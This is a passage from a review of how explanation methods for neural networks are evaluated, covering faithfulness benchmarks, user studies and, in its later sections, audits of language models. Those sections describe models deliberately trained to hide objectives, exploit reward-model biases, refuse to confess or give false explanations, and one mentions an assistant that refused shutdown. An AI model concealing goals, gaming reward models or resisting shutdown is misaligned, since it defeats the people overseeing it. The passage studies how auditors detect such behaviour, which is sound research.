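Guided backpropagation could rank first or last depending on the measure used. On photographs, the faithfulness measures agreed significantly better than random rankings in only 44% of cases, averaged over the methods. Results also varied with the type of data, as LIME had the worst average on photographs but the best on point clouds. Klein and colleagues also found no substantial gain in faithfulness from SmoothGrad or VarGrad, contrary to the ROAR results.

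Within one type of data, most rankings held across datasets and network designs. The main exceptions were LRP and the Grad-CAM family. On transformers, LATEC used an LRP rule that keeps only positive contributions, so its results provide little evidence about newer rules such as AttnLRP. The benchmark only compares methods with one another, so a high rank doesn't establish that a method is faithful.

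Cai and colleagues found that network design had a much larger effect. They measured the gap between a network's accuracy with only the highest-scoring pixels kept and its accuracy with those pixels removed, averaged over different amounts of removal. For integrated gradients, the gap was 21.5 on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, but only 3.3 on SwinT, a transformer. For a version that adds noise along the path from the baseline, the gap was about 30 on both.

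One possible cause is that inputs can cancel each other out. For the function (x1 − x2)² at the point (1, 1), integrated gradients from (0, 0) gives both inputs a score of zero, although changing either one alone would change the output. Adding noise moves the calculation off the straight line where the inputs cancel. Anyone who chooses a method from a benchmark should therefore test it again on their own network.

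### The impossibility theorem

Even an attribution that satisfies attractive mathematical rules may be useless for a particular question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the output on this input and the average output on the baseline.
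- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, every feature gets the score it would have received from its own function alone.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both. The theorem also assumes that the baseline extends beyond the input's neighbourhood and that the possible models include piecewise linear functions, such as ReLU networks.

A one-feature example shows how the proof works. The baseline is 0 and the input is 1. Model A computes f = x. Model B rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls by 1 for every unit of x, so it also reaches 1 at x = 1. Completeness gives the feature a score of 1 in both models. But a small increase in x from 1 raises A's output and lowers B's, so a user can't tell from the score whether to increase or decrease x to get a higher output.

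The general proof constructs such a model for any score and any behaviour near the input. A test that sees only the score therefore can't distinguish two local behaviours in every possible model. In the theorem's terms,

share of one behaviour correctly identified ≤ 1 − share of the other correctly identified

where each share is the test's worst case over all models with that behaviour. Random guessing achieves the same. The horse network illustrates a related error: the shape has a Shapley value of 0.25, but while the tag is at 1, no change to the shape affects the output.

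Trained networks may be easier to explain than the worst case covered by a theorem, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed single features by up to 10% of their range. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

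The theorem does not cover LRP in many networks, because biases absorb some of the relevance and the scores no longer add up to the output. This is little reason to prefer LRP. The theorem does not cover the plain gradient either, and the gradient reliably answers questions about sufficiently small changes.

For larger changes, someone with a specific question can answer it directly by running the model on changed inputs. Suppose an output can't change faster than its input, and a user wants to know whether moving one feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by at least 0.01. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, five random trials would detect such an effect with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, with no false positives. The number of trials needed rises steeply when features can act together. For ten features, a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 trials, which is slow but possible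 for a small model.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for some very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. To avoid the problem, it proposes scoring groups of features instead of single ones.

### Tests that match the explanation

No single score can rank all five families of explanation, because they predict the effects of different interventions. A counterfactual has no scores for a deletion curve, and removing pixels from a photograph doesn't show whether a training example mattered. But all five families can be tested by comparing a predicted effect with the observed one.

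| Explanation | Matching test | Evidence against the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Run the network on the edited input, then undo the edits one at a time | The answer doesn't change, or undoing the supposedly decisive edit doesn't restore it |
| Relevance propagation and other attributions | Remove or alter parts of the input, preferably in ways the network knows | Parts with high scores have little effect, or parts with low scores have a large one |
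| Activation maximisation | Add the pictured feature to real photographs, or remove it, and record the unit's activation | The activation doesn't follow the feature |
| Influence functions | Retrain without the top-ranked examples, or on many random subsets, as for the linear datamodeling score | The behaviour changes no more than after removing random examples, or the scores fail to predict the results |
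| Self-explanation | Change the stated reason in the input and ask again in a new conversation | The answer stays the same |
| Activation verbaliser | Edit one claim in the description and steer the activation to match | The output doesn't follow the edited claim |

These results need careful interpretation, because an answer may have more than one sufficient reason, and removing only one may change nothing. Removing the suspected reasons together as well as separately can reveal this.

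### Stability is a separate requirement

In several families of methods, someone can make explanations misleading while barely changing the model's behaviour. Sarpong and Commey describe this as well documented for attribution maps, and Geirhos and colleagues showed it for activation maximisation by deliberately altering networks. An auditor who receives an explanation from an interested party therefore needs to know whether it passes a faithfulness test on the original model and input, and whether it still holds after small changes to either.

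Stability doesn't imply faithfulness, since a method that produced the same heatmap for every picture would be perfectly stable. A faithful explanation may also be unstable. On the input (1, 0.49), the horse network's second hidden unit is inactive, and LRP gives the shape 1 and the tag 0.49. On (1, 0.51), the unit becomes active, and LRP gives the shape 0 and the tag 1.53. The score rises only from 1.49 to 1.53 and the answer is still "not horse", but the attribution changes completely because the network has switched to a different calculation.

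## Do these explanations help people predict what a network will do?

A reader may be unable to predict a network's next answer even from a heatmap that passes every test of faithfulness. To find out whether explanations help with prediction, researchers show people some of a network's answers with explanations and ask them to predict further answers. They compare the results with predictions by people who saw no explanations, or with the same people's earlier predictions. A forward test uses new inputs, while a counterfactual test uses altered versions of inputs whose answers people have already seen.

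Someone who has seen only ordinary photographs and the horse network's answers to them will probably expect "not horse" for a tag with no animal, (0, 1). Heatmaps with all the relevance on the tag should lead her to expect "horse", which is correct, since the score is 3. But if every test photograph contains both a horse and a tag, or neither, she will predict equally well without the heatmaps. A good test therefore needs inputs on which common sense gives the wrong prediction.

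### Film reviews and income records

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, chose inputs so that the network was wrong on half of them, so people could not succeed at predicting its output by giving the true answer. In the forward tests, they also kept the explained inputs separate from the test inputs, because an explanation can reveal the network's answer. For example, LIME displays the network's predicted probability.

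Thirty-two students made 2,166 predictions about whether a network would call a film review positive or a person's income high. They made each prediction before and after seeing explanations. Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of one word, that is nearly always enough to produce the network's answer. The prototype method uses a network that classifies an input by its similarity to stored examples, and shows the closest one. The boundary method, a form of counterfactual explanation, edits the input step by step until the answer flips. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the same predictions grouped once by type of data and once by type of test.

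| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward tests | Counterfactual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only LIME's gain on income records and the prototype method's gain on counterfactual tests were statistically significant. With 20 comparisons, about one would reach significance by chance. The margins of error were 8 to 13 points, so the other methods may also have helped.

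A true explanation may not be enough to help people predict what a network will do. In one example, the network classified a film review as positive, and Anchor identified the word "bittersweet" as the reason. When "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and two other words changed, the network classified the review as negative. After people saw the explanations, only 7 of 13 predictions about the altered review were right. Anchor's rule covered only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it gave no basis for predicting how the network would classify a review without it.

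The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the network's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. The combined explanations were among the highest rated, but they did not clearly improve the students' predictions.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) used artificial pictures and asked people to identify the features that biased a network. People did no better with counterfactuals or concept-based explanations than with no explanation. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) points out that few papers proposing counterfactual methods test them on users.

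Some studies ask people which counterfactuals they prefer. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) reports that the preferences of 20 online workers matched the standard measure of closeness in only 64% of cases. One likely reason is that people have their own views of how much effort a change would take. This is a good reason to let applicants set the distances in a counterfactual search, but a preferred counterfactual may still not help anyone predict the model's other answers.

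### When a heatmap is enough

Colin and colleagues ran a larger test of heatmaps, with 1,150 online participants and about 30 people in each condition. Participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers, predicted its answers to seven new pictures, and repeated this twice with new examples. They saw no heatmaps while predicting. A control group studied heatmaps that had nothing to do with the classifier, in case any heatmap made people pay more attention. The table shows average accuracy over the three rounds.

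| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Two species of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |

The husky classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, so a heatmap highlighting the background revealed most of the rule. Grad-CAM raised people's accuracy in predicting the classifier's answers by 21 percentage points. None of the six methods tested helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest this was because the highlighted regions looked too similar in the two species. Someone who learns that the ears matter still doesn't know which ear shape leads to which answer. Across the three tasks, heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions looked more alike, though three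 tasks is a small sample.

Scores on deletion tests did not indicate which heatmaps would help people predict what a network would do, and some of the highest-scoring methods were among the least useful. But the methods differed in how their heatmaps looked, so the result does not show that faithfulness is irrelevant to readers.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied only the accuracy of the highlighting to test whether it affected people's predictions. They invented a classifier for wavy line graphs, so they knew exactly which stretch of each line determined the answer. Each of 200 people saw highlighting that overlapped with the correct stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. They made 20 practice predictions with feedback, then 20 more without feedback. Predictions were less accurate at 70% overlap than at 100%, but accuracy did not fall further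 at 55%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. A small improvement in a faithfulness score may therefore not help people predict the classifier's answers, although a large error in the highlighting can make their predictions worse.

Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants predicted much better than chance. Some of those who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier used.

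### Heatmaps against similar training pictures

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared heatmaps with examples from the training data. The 320 participants judged whether a classifier's label for a picture was correct. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three training pictures with that label that produced the most similar activations in the network.

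On everyday objects and animals, people's accuracy was 72.4% with no explanation, 72.6% with Grad-CAM and 76.1% with the training pictures. It was 72.1% with a heatmap made without using the classifier, so most of what the heatmaps showed seems to have been of little use for this task. Training pictures can reveal a mistake directly, for example when the bird in the photograph lacks the colours of the birds in the training pictures.

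The training pictures lowered people's accuracy on dog breeds from 61.7% to 57.2%. Many people cannot tell similar breeds apart, so three pictures of a similar breed made a wrong label more convincing. However, a third of the test pictures were adversarial. On ordinary photographs, weighted by how often each kind occurred, people with the training pictures were right 82.9% of the time, slightly more often than the classifier alone.

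These results do not transfer directly to influence functions, because how closely a training picture resembles the one being labelled may be a poor guide to how much it influenced the answer. A person could also use the pictures to check a label without learning anything about how the network chose it.

### Optimised images against photographs

Ordinary photographs have helped people predict what activates a single unit at least as well as images made by activation maximisation. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people synthetic images or photographs that strongly activated a unit in InceptionV1, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. The ten people in the main experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs,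 compared with 50% for guessing. They were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. A second experiment, with 23 people, gave similar results and found no significant difference between experts and beginners.

This test probably favours photographs, because matching one photograph to another is easier than matching it to a strange synthetic image. Synthetic images are supposed to be better at isolating the cause of a unit's response. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered a different square in each of two copies. Participants had to choose the copy that would activate the unit more.

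With 50 online workers in each group, accuracy was 60% with no reference pictures, 67% with synthetic ones and 66–67% with photographs or mixtures. Simple rules that used no reference pictures, such as choosing the copy of the image with the main object uncovered, reached 63%. Photographs no longer had an advantage over synthetic images, and the two helped about equally. Performance varied greatly between units, and a smaller or better-shaped patch might separate causes more precisely. Still, these results give no reason to prefer synthetic images when good photographs are available.

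### Confident readers of fluent text

Language models' self-explanations can make people more confident without making them much better at predicting the models' answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to variations on yes-or-no questions, first without and then with GPT-4's explanation of its answer to the original question. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. This gain of about 15 correct predictions out of 700 could easily be chance.

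Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also determined the answer to the new question. Others included a persuasive detail that led people to change a correct prediction to a wrong one. In one case, GPT-4's explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly inferred how GPT-4 would answer a question about police officers.

Language models that made the same kind of prediction improved much more, by about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 31 for a weaker one. Mayne and colleagues' observers were also language models, which is a reason for caution about their positive results. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also used a language model as the reader, and the benefit of self-explanations compared with attributions put into words varied with the model and the format.

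People often use explanations to decide whether to believe an answer, which is different from predicting one. For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited 125 high-school graduates to judge DeepSeek-R1's answers to difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for correct judgements. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's precision and recall figures.

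| Text shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. The figures only partly support this. Both made people accept more wrong answers, but they increased acceptance of right answers considerably more. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest, at 47%, when people saw no explanation. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance. Arguments both for and against an answer look the most promising, because only they clearly reduced acceptance of wrong answers in this sample.

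Palod and colleagues cite earlier studies that give stronger reasons for concern. In one, explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong. Showing sources or inconsistencies made people rely less on the wrong answers. In another study, people who saw an unfaithful explanation by itself trusted it as much as a genuine one. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) also cites evidence that tone, length and visual cues affect trust.

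### Easy to read, easy to over-read

People can take in a heatmap or a written explanation in seconds, and can read too much into it just as quickly. Someone who sees a fox's ears highlighted in a heatmap may conclude that the network recognises their shape, which the heatmap doesn't show. A written explanation may already contain an unsupported claim like this, stated as confidently as the rest.

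The meaning of influence lists and optimised images is less obvious, so the reader has to interpret them. Grosse and colleagues' list for an assistant that refused to be shut down included a story about a man dying of thirst, and the reader has to guess that the connection is survival. This extra effort doesn't make the explanations more faithful, and two readers may interpret the same list differently.

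### Explanations without a use

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that explanations "rarely influence real-world workflows" because researchers build methods before deciding who will use them and for what. For instance, a heatmap may correctly mark a lesion that a radiologist has already found but not help her decide what to do about it.

One study used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences. About 77% proposed new methods and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% included user studies. These figures are approximate because the model agreed with the researchers on 88% of a sample of 25 answers. The count left out conferences on human–computer interaction, where human studies are more common.

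In a separate survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, 38% had trouble fitting explanations into their work and 44% did not know how to check their quality. Yet 44% said the explanations helped significantly, and another 32% said moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people with good experiences may have been more likely to respond, and that practitioners sometimes like explanations they misunderstand. Still, the survey is some evidence against the claim that explanations rarely matter in practice.

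The husky experiment is the strongest counterexample among the controlled tests, although it took place outside any real workflow. Grad-CAM helped people discover a rule they would not have guessed, and a developer could respond by collecting photographs of wolves on grass and huskies in snow. Nguyen and colleagues also cite work in which attributions helped people predict patients' risk of low blood oxygen from medical data, but in a house-price experiment they cite, attributions helped little and sometimes made people's decisions worse.

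## Which methods help when the right answer can be checked?

The husky experiment worked as a test because the researchers knew that the classifier relied on the background. Nobody knows what most networks rely on, but researchers can create a checkable answer in two ways. They can train a rule into a model and see which methods recover it, or they can leave the model alone, edit its prompt and measure how often its behaviour changes. Planting a rule gives them the complete answer but makes the model artificial. Prompt edits test the model's natural behaviour, though each one shows only whether that particular change matters.

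Large studies of both kinds found in 2026 that most tools for looking inside a language model added little or nothing. Several earlier audits of deliberately misaligned models had found that such tools helped.

### Planted decision trees

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, to answer yes or no according to hidden rules. Each prompt described a case with ten fields. In one scenario, the case was a car, with fields such as brand, colour and price, and the model had to recommend whether to buy it. The other scenarios concerned films to watch and possible violations of a safety policy. Every rule was a decision tree, a series of questions such as "Is the car from 2010 or earlier?" that ends in a yes or a no. Each tree used one to four of the fields, and the researchers kept only models that followed their tree in more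 than 95% of test cases.

A third of the models also learned to give the true reason for each answer. Another third learned to give a false reason, taken from a different tree that used none of the same fields, and the rest learned only to answer. This design addresses what Zhong and colleagues call the elicitation confounder. If a model reveals its rule when someone asks, an internal tool that reveals the same rule has added nothing, but a study that never tried asking will give the tool the credit. They prove a limit on how much a tool can add:

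0 ≤ best accuracy with the tool − best accuracy without it ≤ √(I/2)

I is the information the tool's output provides about the model's answer to a new case, beyond what an observer could work out from that case, the earlier cases and the model's own explanation. It is measured in nats, each about 1.4 bits. If I is 0, the tool can't help, and a gain of 5 percentage points requires at least 0.005 nats. The theorem assumes a perfect observer, though, and a real one may benefit from a tool that only presents the same information more clearly.

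In the experiment, GPT-5.1 received ten random cases with the model's answers, plus the output of one tool, and wrote the rule it inferred. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 other cases. To get a model's own explanation, the researchers started its reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and let it continue for ten tokens.

RelP scored each field by relevance, and the plain gradient scored each by sensitivity. The logit lens treats activations from intermediate layers as if they came from the last layer and converts them into scores for possible next tokens. Circuit tracing estimates how internal features influence one another as the model produces an answer. The table shows average accuracy on the 90 cases, with margins of error of about two points.

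| Added to the ten cases | Models with true explanations | Models without explanations | Models with false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Gradient | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

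When the models' explanations of themselves were true, asking for them worked at least as well as using any internal tool. When the explanations were false or missing, the gradient added about 3 points and RelP added about 4 to 5. The sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and circuit tracing did not reliably help.

RelP's advantage looks smaller beside another of the researchers' baselines, a program that generated decision trees, kept those that fitted the ten cases and took a majority vote among them. The program had no access to the models' internals but scored 77.1% on the models without explanations and 78.5% on those with false explanations. Knowing that the rule was a tree therefore helped nearly as much as having RelP's scores, but an auditor of a real model would not usually know the rule's form.

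RelP helped the agent more with identifying the right fields than with recovering the whole rule. Zhong and colleagues measured field identification with the F1 score, which combines the share of named fields that belong to the rule with the share of the rule's fields that the agent named. For four-field trees in models without explanations, RelP raised F1 from 34.0% to 56.7%, but accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8%. Such a tree contains 15 questions, many with numerical thresholds, and ten cases are too few to determine them all. With only three cases, the baseline had even less evidence, and RelP's lead in accuracy was about ten points.

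The researchers also had a coding agent, Claude Code, try to improve on these methods. After 78 experiments, 25.5 hours and about $600 in computing costs, its best version beat RelP by only one or two points.

A single audit can go badly wrong even with the best tool. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) ran the RelP agent five times on a model with a three-field rule. The agent's accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%, and it never found the complete rule. On a model with a one-field rule, it scored 100% every time.

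### Why the gradient helped

Zhong and colleagues examined what determined the score each tool gave a field. They used 80 models from the car scenario and the five fields with only two possible values, such as brand. They calculated how much of the variation in scores they could explain by knowing which field was being scored, then how much more by adding the field's value, and then by adding whether the field belonged to the rule. Suppose a tool gives "brand" a score of 5 and "colour" a score of 1 in every model. The field's identity then explains all the variation, and the scores can't help anyone tell which models use the brand.

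| Tool | Which field | Its value | Whether it is in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder, common features given less weight | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, features chosen by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

A model that reads about a BMW will represent the brand whether or not the brand affects its answer. Likewise, "a faint horse and a clear tag" describes the horse network's input but doesn't show which of the two can change its score.

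The test also suits attribution unusually well, because the correct answer is a rule about a few labelled fields and an attribution scores each field. If the rule concerned sarcasm or a user's apparent mood, there would be no field to score. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that real behaviour may depend on features the input expresses only indirectly.

The original training may have put the logit lens at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues retrained the 80 car models that gave no explanations, with the same rules but a training method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The original models had lost some general ability. Their conversation scores were 86% of the base model's, and a judge could tell their reasoning from the base model's 77% of the time, compared with 55% after retraining. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities recovered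 most. This is only a correlation, but it makes the logit lens's failure weaker evidence about ordinary models.

### Edits to real prompts

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, avoided planted rules altogether. Their system, CHIVE, finds odd behaviour in ordinary models and looks for its causes:

1. The model under study answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
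2. A stronger language model, Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the answers to a prompt. It writes a yes-or-no question that identifies this behaviour.
3. The same model edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and collects 30 new answers each time. A separate model applies the yes-or-no question to every answer.
4. A judge checks whether the results support the proposed explanation.

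In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers, for example by giving it as 2 to 9. When the investigator renamed the parameters a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. With the names "upper" and "lower", it still appeared 57% of the time. Removing the surrounding program made no real difference, so the investigator could rule out the program as the cause.

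The researchers then tested how well a language model could predict which edits would be effective. An edit counted as effective if it changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it changed it by at most 15. The model read the original conversation and estimated the probability that a proposed edit would be effective. It could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. The table gives the results for 1,294 edits to Gemma's prompts. Each score is the probability that an effective edit received a higher estimate than an ineffective one, so guessing would give 0.5.

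| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the three predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini considerably worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B and when the researchers allowed more tool calls.

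The tools' output usually mentioned both the behaviour and the thing an edit would change, but hardly ever connected them. The natural language autoencoder's text described one as causing the other for only 3 of 479 effective edits (0.6%). Vaguer clues were common, but mostly repeated what was already visible in the conversation.

Sometimes the descriptions were misleading. Gemma once passed a tool the name of a streaming channel, "xqc", that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from another tool's default setting, and it stopped doing this when the setting was changed. The autoencoder's descriptions kept referring to famous streamers, so Opus wrongly predicted that changing the default would have no effect. In other cases the descriptions helped Opus correct a bad guess. Overall, the autoencoder made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy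 fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't.

Karvonen and colleagues did not test gradients or relevance propagation, so their results don't contradict RelP's success in Pando. They also excluded tools that alter the prompt or the activations, because these come close to running the experiment.

Anyone with access to the model should run the experiment. An investigation costs about $1.90 in Opus charges, excluding the computing for the model under study. The researchers defend their test as a stand-in for questions that no clean edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. That is reasonable, although a tool that fails on mistakes in code might still detect such suspicion.

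They also question how much the natural language autoencoder contributed to its best-known case studies. They described four of the behaviours to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, left out the causes the autoencoder had suggested, and asked for five guesses at the cause. Both models named the reported cause within their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. But investigators would still need to check the guesses, and the autoencoder may have helped them decide which one to pursue.

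### Teaching a model to predict the edits

The same experiments can serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed Qwen3-8B its own conversations and trained it on 36,824 questions about whether a given edit would change its behaviour. Collecting the investigations for this training cost about $26,000. They also trained the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on investigations it had run on itself.

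They then tested both models on planted hints, which the training had not included. The models had to say whether removing the hint would change their answer. The accuracies below are calculated from the paper's rates of correct and false "yes" answers. The correct answer was "yes" in half the cases, so guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Hint | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8, reading the conversation |
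|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | User's opinion on a moral dispute | 50.0% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Suggested exam answer | 50.0% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | User's opinion on a moral dispute | 50.0% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Suggested exam answer | 59.0% | 72.0% | 79.5% |

Before training, the smaller model almost always output "yes" and the larger one rarely did. After training, both came close to Opus on new edits to ordinary conversations.

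This does not seem to be self-knowledge, because Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well as Qwen did, and the reverse was also true. Li and colleagues had found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models, but only on planted hints. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the advantage may be fragile or may take more data to appear across such varied behaviour.

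Free-form explanations did worse. The untrained models' self-explanations did not help any of five observers predict the effects of edits. After the models were trained on CHIVE's explanations, their self-explanations helped the weaker observers but misled the stronger ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. Mayne and colleagues got much better results from self-explanations, but mostly for decisions about structured records. CHIVE selects for odd behaviour, which a model's usual criteria are less likely to explain. For instance, when Qwen3-8B was asked to choose two programmes from a list of 14, it attributed its choice of *Phineas and Ferb* to the show's fame in its reasoning. It chose the show in all 30 answers when the show was first in the list, but in only 4 when the show was last.

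### Audits in which internal tools helped

In 2025 Marks and colleagues gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 a hidden objective. They trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The study supposedly found 52 biases that all reward models share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. Three of four teams of human auditors discovered the objective.

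Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later set an AI agent the same task. The agent's report had to show that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited documented biases. Agents could do this with only conversation and a natural language autoencoder, without access to the invented documents. The autoencoder was not trained on the documents either, but it started as a copy of the model under investigation, which had learned from them. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found the phrase "known reward model biases" in the autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations. Sparse autoencoders revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but not the connection with reward models.

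The autoencoder's success has limits. The output of one trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models, so an auditor who picked the wrong layer would have missed the objective. The autoencoder also gave no benefit to agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training, because that text included the invented documents and a search for "reward model" found them almost at once. It did help agents that could also search the data from later training, because they mostly looked there instead. The researchers had also extended an earlier grading scheme to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals. They did so because the old scheme undervalued such reports, but the change favours the tool they were testing.

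*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range of targets. It used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, trained to cover 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery and a bias towards Russia's interests. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. All had further training not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and submitted ten guesses.

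The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary conversation and 58.0% with the best tool, which had no access to the target model's internals. This tool used another language model to write varied pieces of text for the target to continue outside the usual chat format.

Internal tools helped only with models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, where they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made little difference for models trained on conversations and given the same milder training. With the stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by about 3.5 to 4 points.

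How effective a method looks depends on what it is compared with. In one example, ordinary investigations detected a model's opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts. Investigations succeeded in 8 of 16 attempts with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with better prompting.

### Why the results conflict

Training a model narrowly on one behaviour can leave an obvious trace. If a model has learned to keep the word "moon" secret, the concept may be active at the start of its reply even when the conversation has nothing to do with the moon, so an auditor only has to look for a concept that doesn't belong. Karvonen and colleagues point out that natural behaviour usually lacks such a clue, because its cause is already in the prompt. If the prompt contains "max" and "min", for example, a description that mentions them gives the predictor no new information.

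Whether a tool helps also depends on the planted behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained 163 versions of Llama 3.1 8B with biases in answering medical questions. All three internal tools tested helped an auditing agent find a bias towards low doses for Asian patients. For a bias towards aggressive treatment of young patients, one of the tools, which steers the model towards honesty, made the agent less successful. In one audit, the steered model gave an answer with an invented prescription for lithium, and the agent used its whole budget in one attempt on a supposed link between lithium and bipolar disorder. The models used the racial bias in their written reasoning in 79% of the relevant answers and the age bias in only 9%, which largely explains why the racial bias was easier to find even without internal tools.

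The tasks also differed between studies. A recurring theme is enough to reveal that a model has learned about reward-model bias, and verbalisers are better at themes than at details. Predicting the effect of an edit requires knowing whether a particular feature caused a particular behaviour, and the descriptions almost never include this. Pando's agents had to identify which parts of the input mattered, which is what attribution measures.

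An internal tool looks better when compared with a weak alternative. In Pando, the alternative was ten random cases, and the agent could not choose its own. In CHIVE, it was a leading model that had read the whole conversation and already predicted most edits correctly. In AuditBench, internal tools sometimes beat a fairly small agent's unaided questions, but they did not beat more systematic questioning. The audits are good evidence that activations can reveal a planted secret, but much weaker evidence that an auditor needs activations to find it.

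### The missing comparisons

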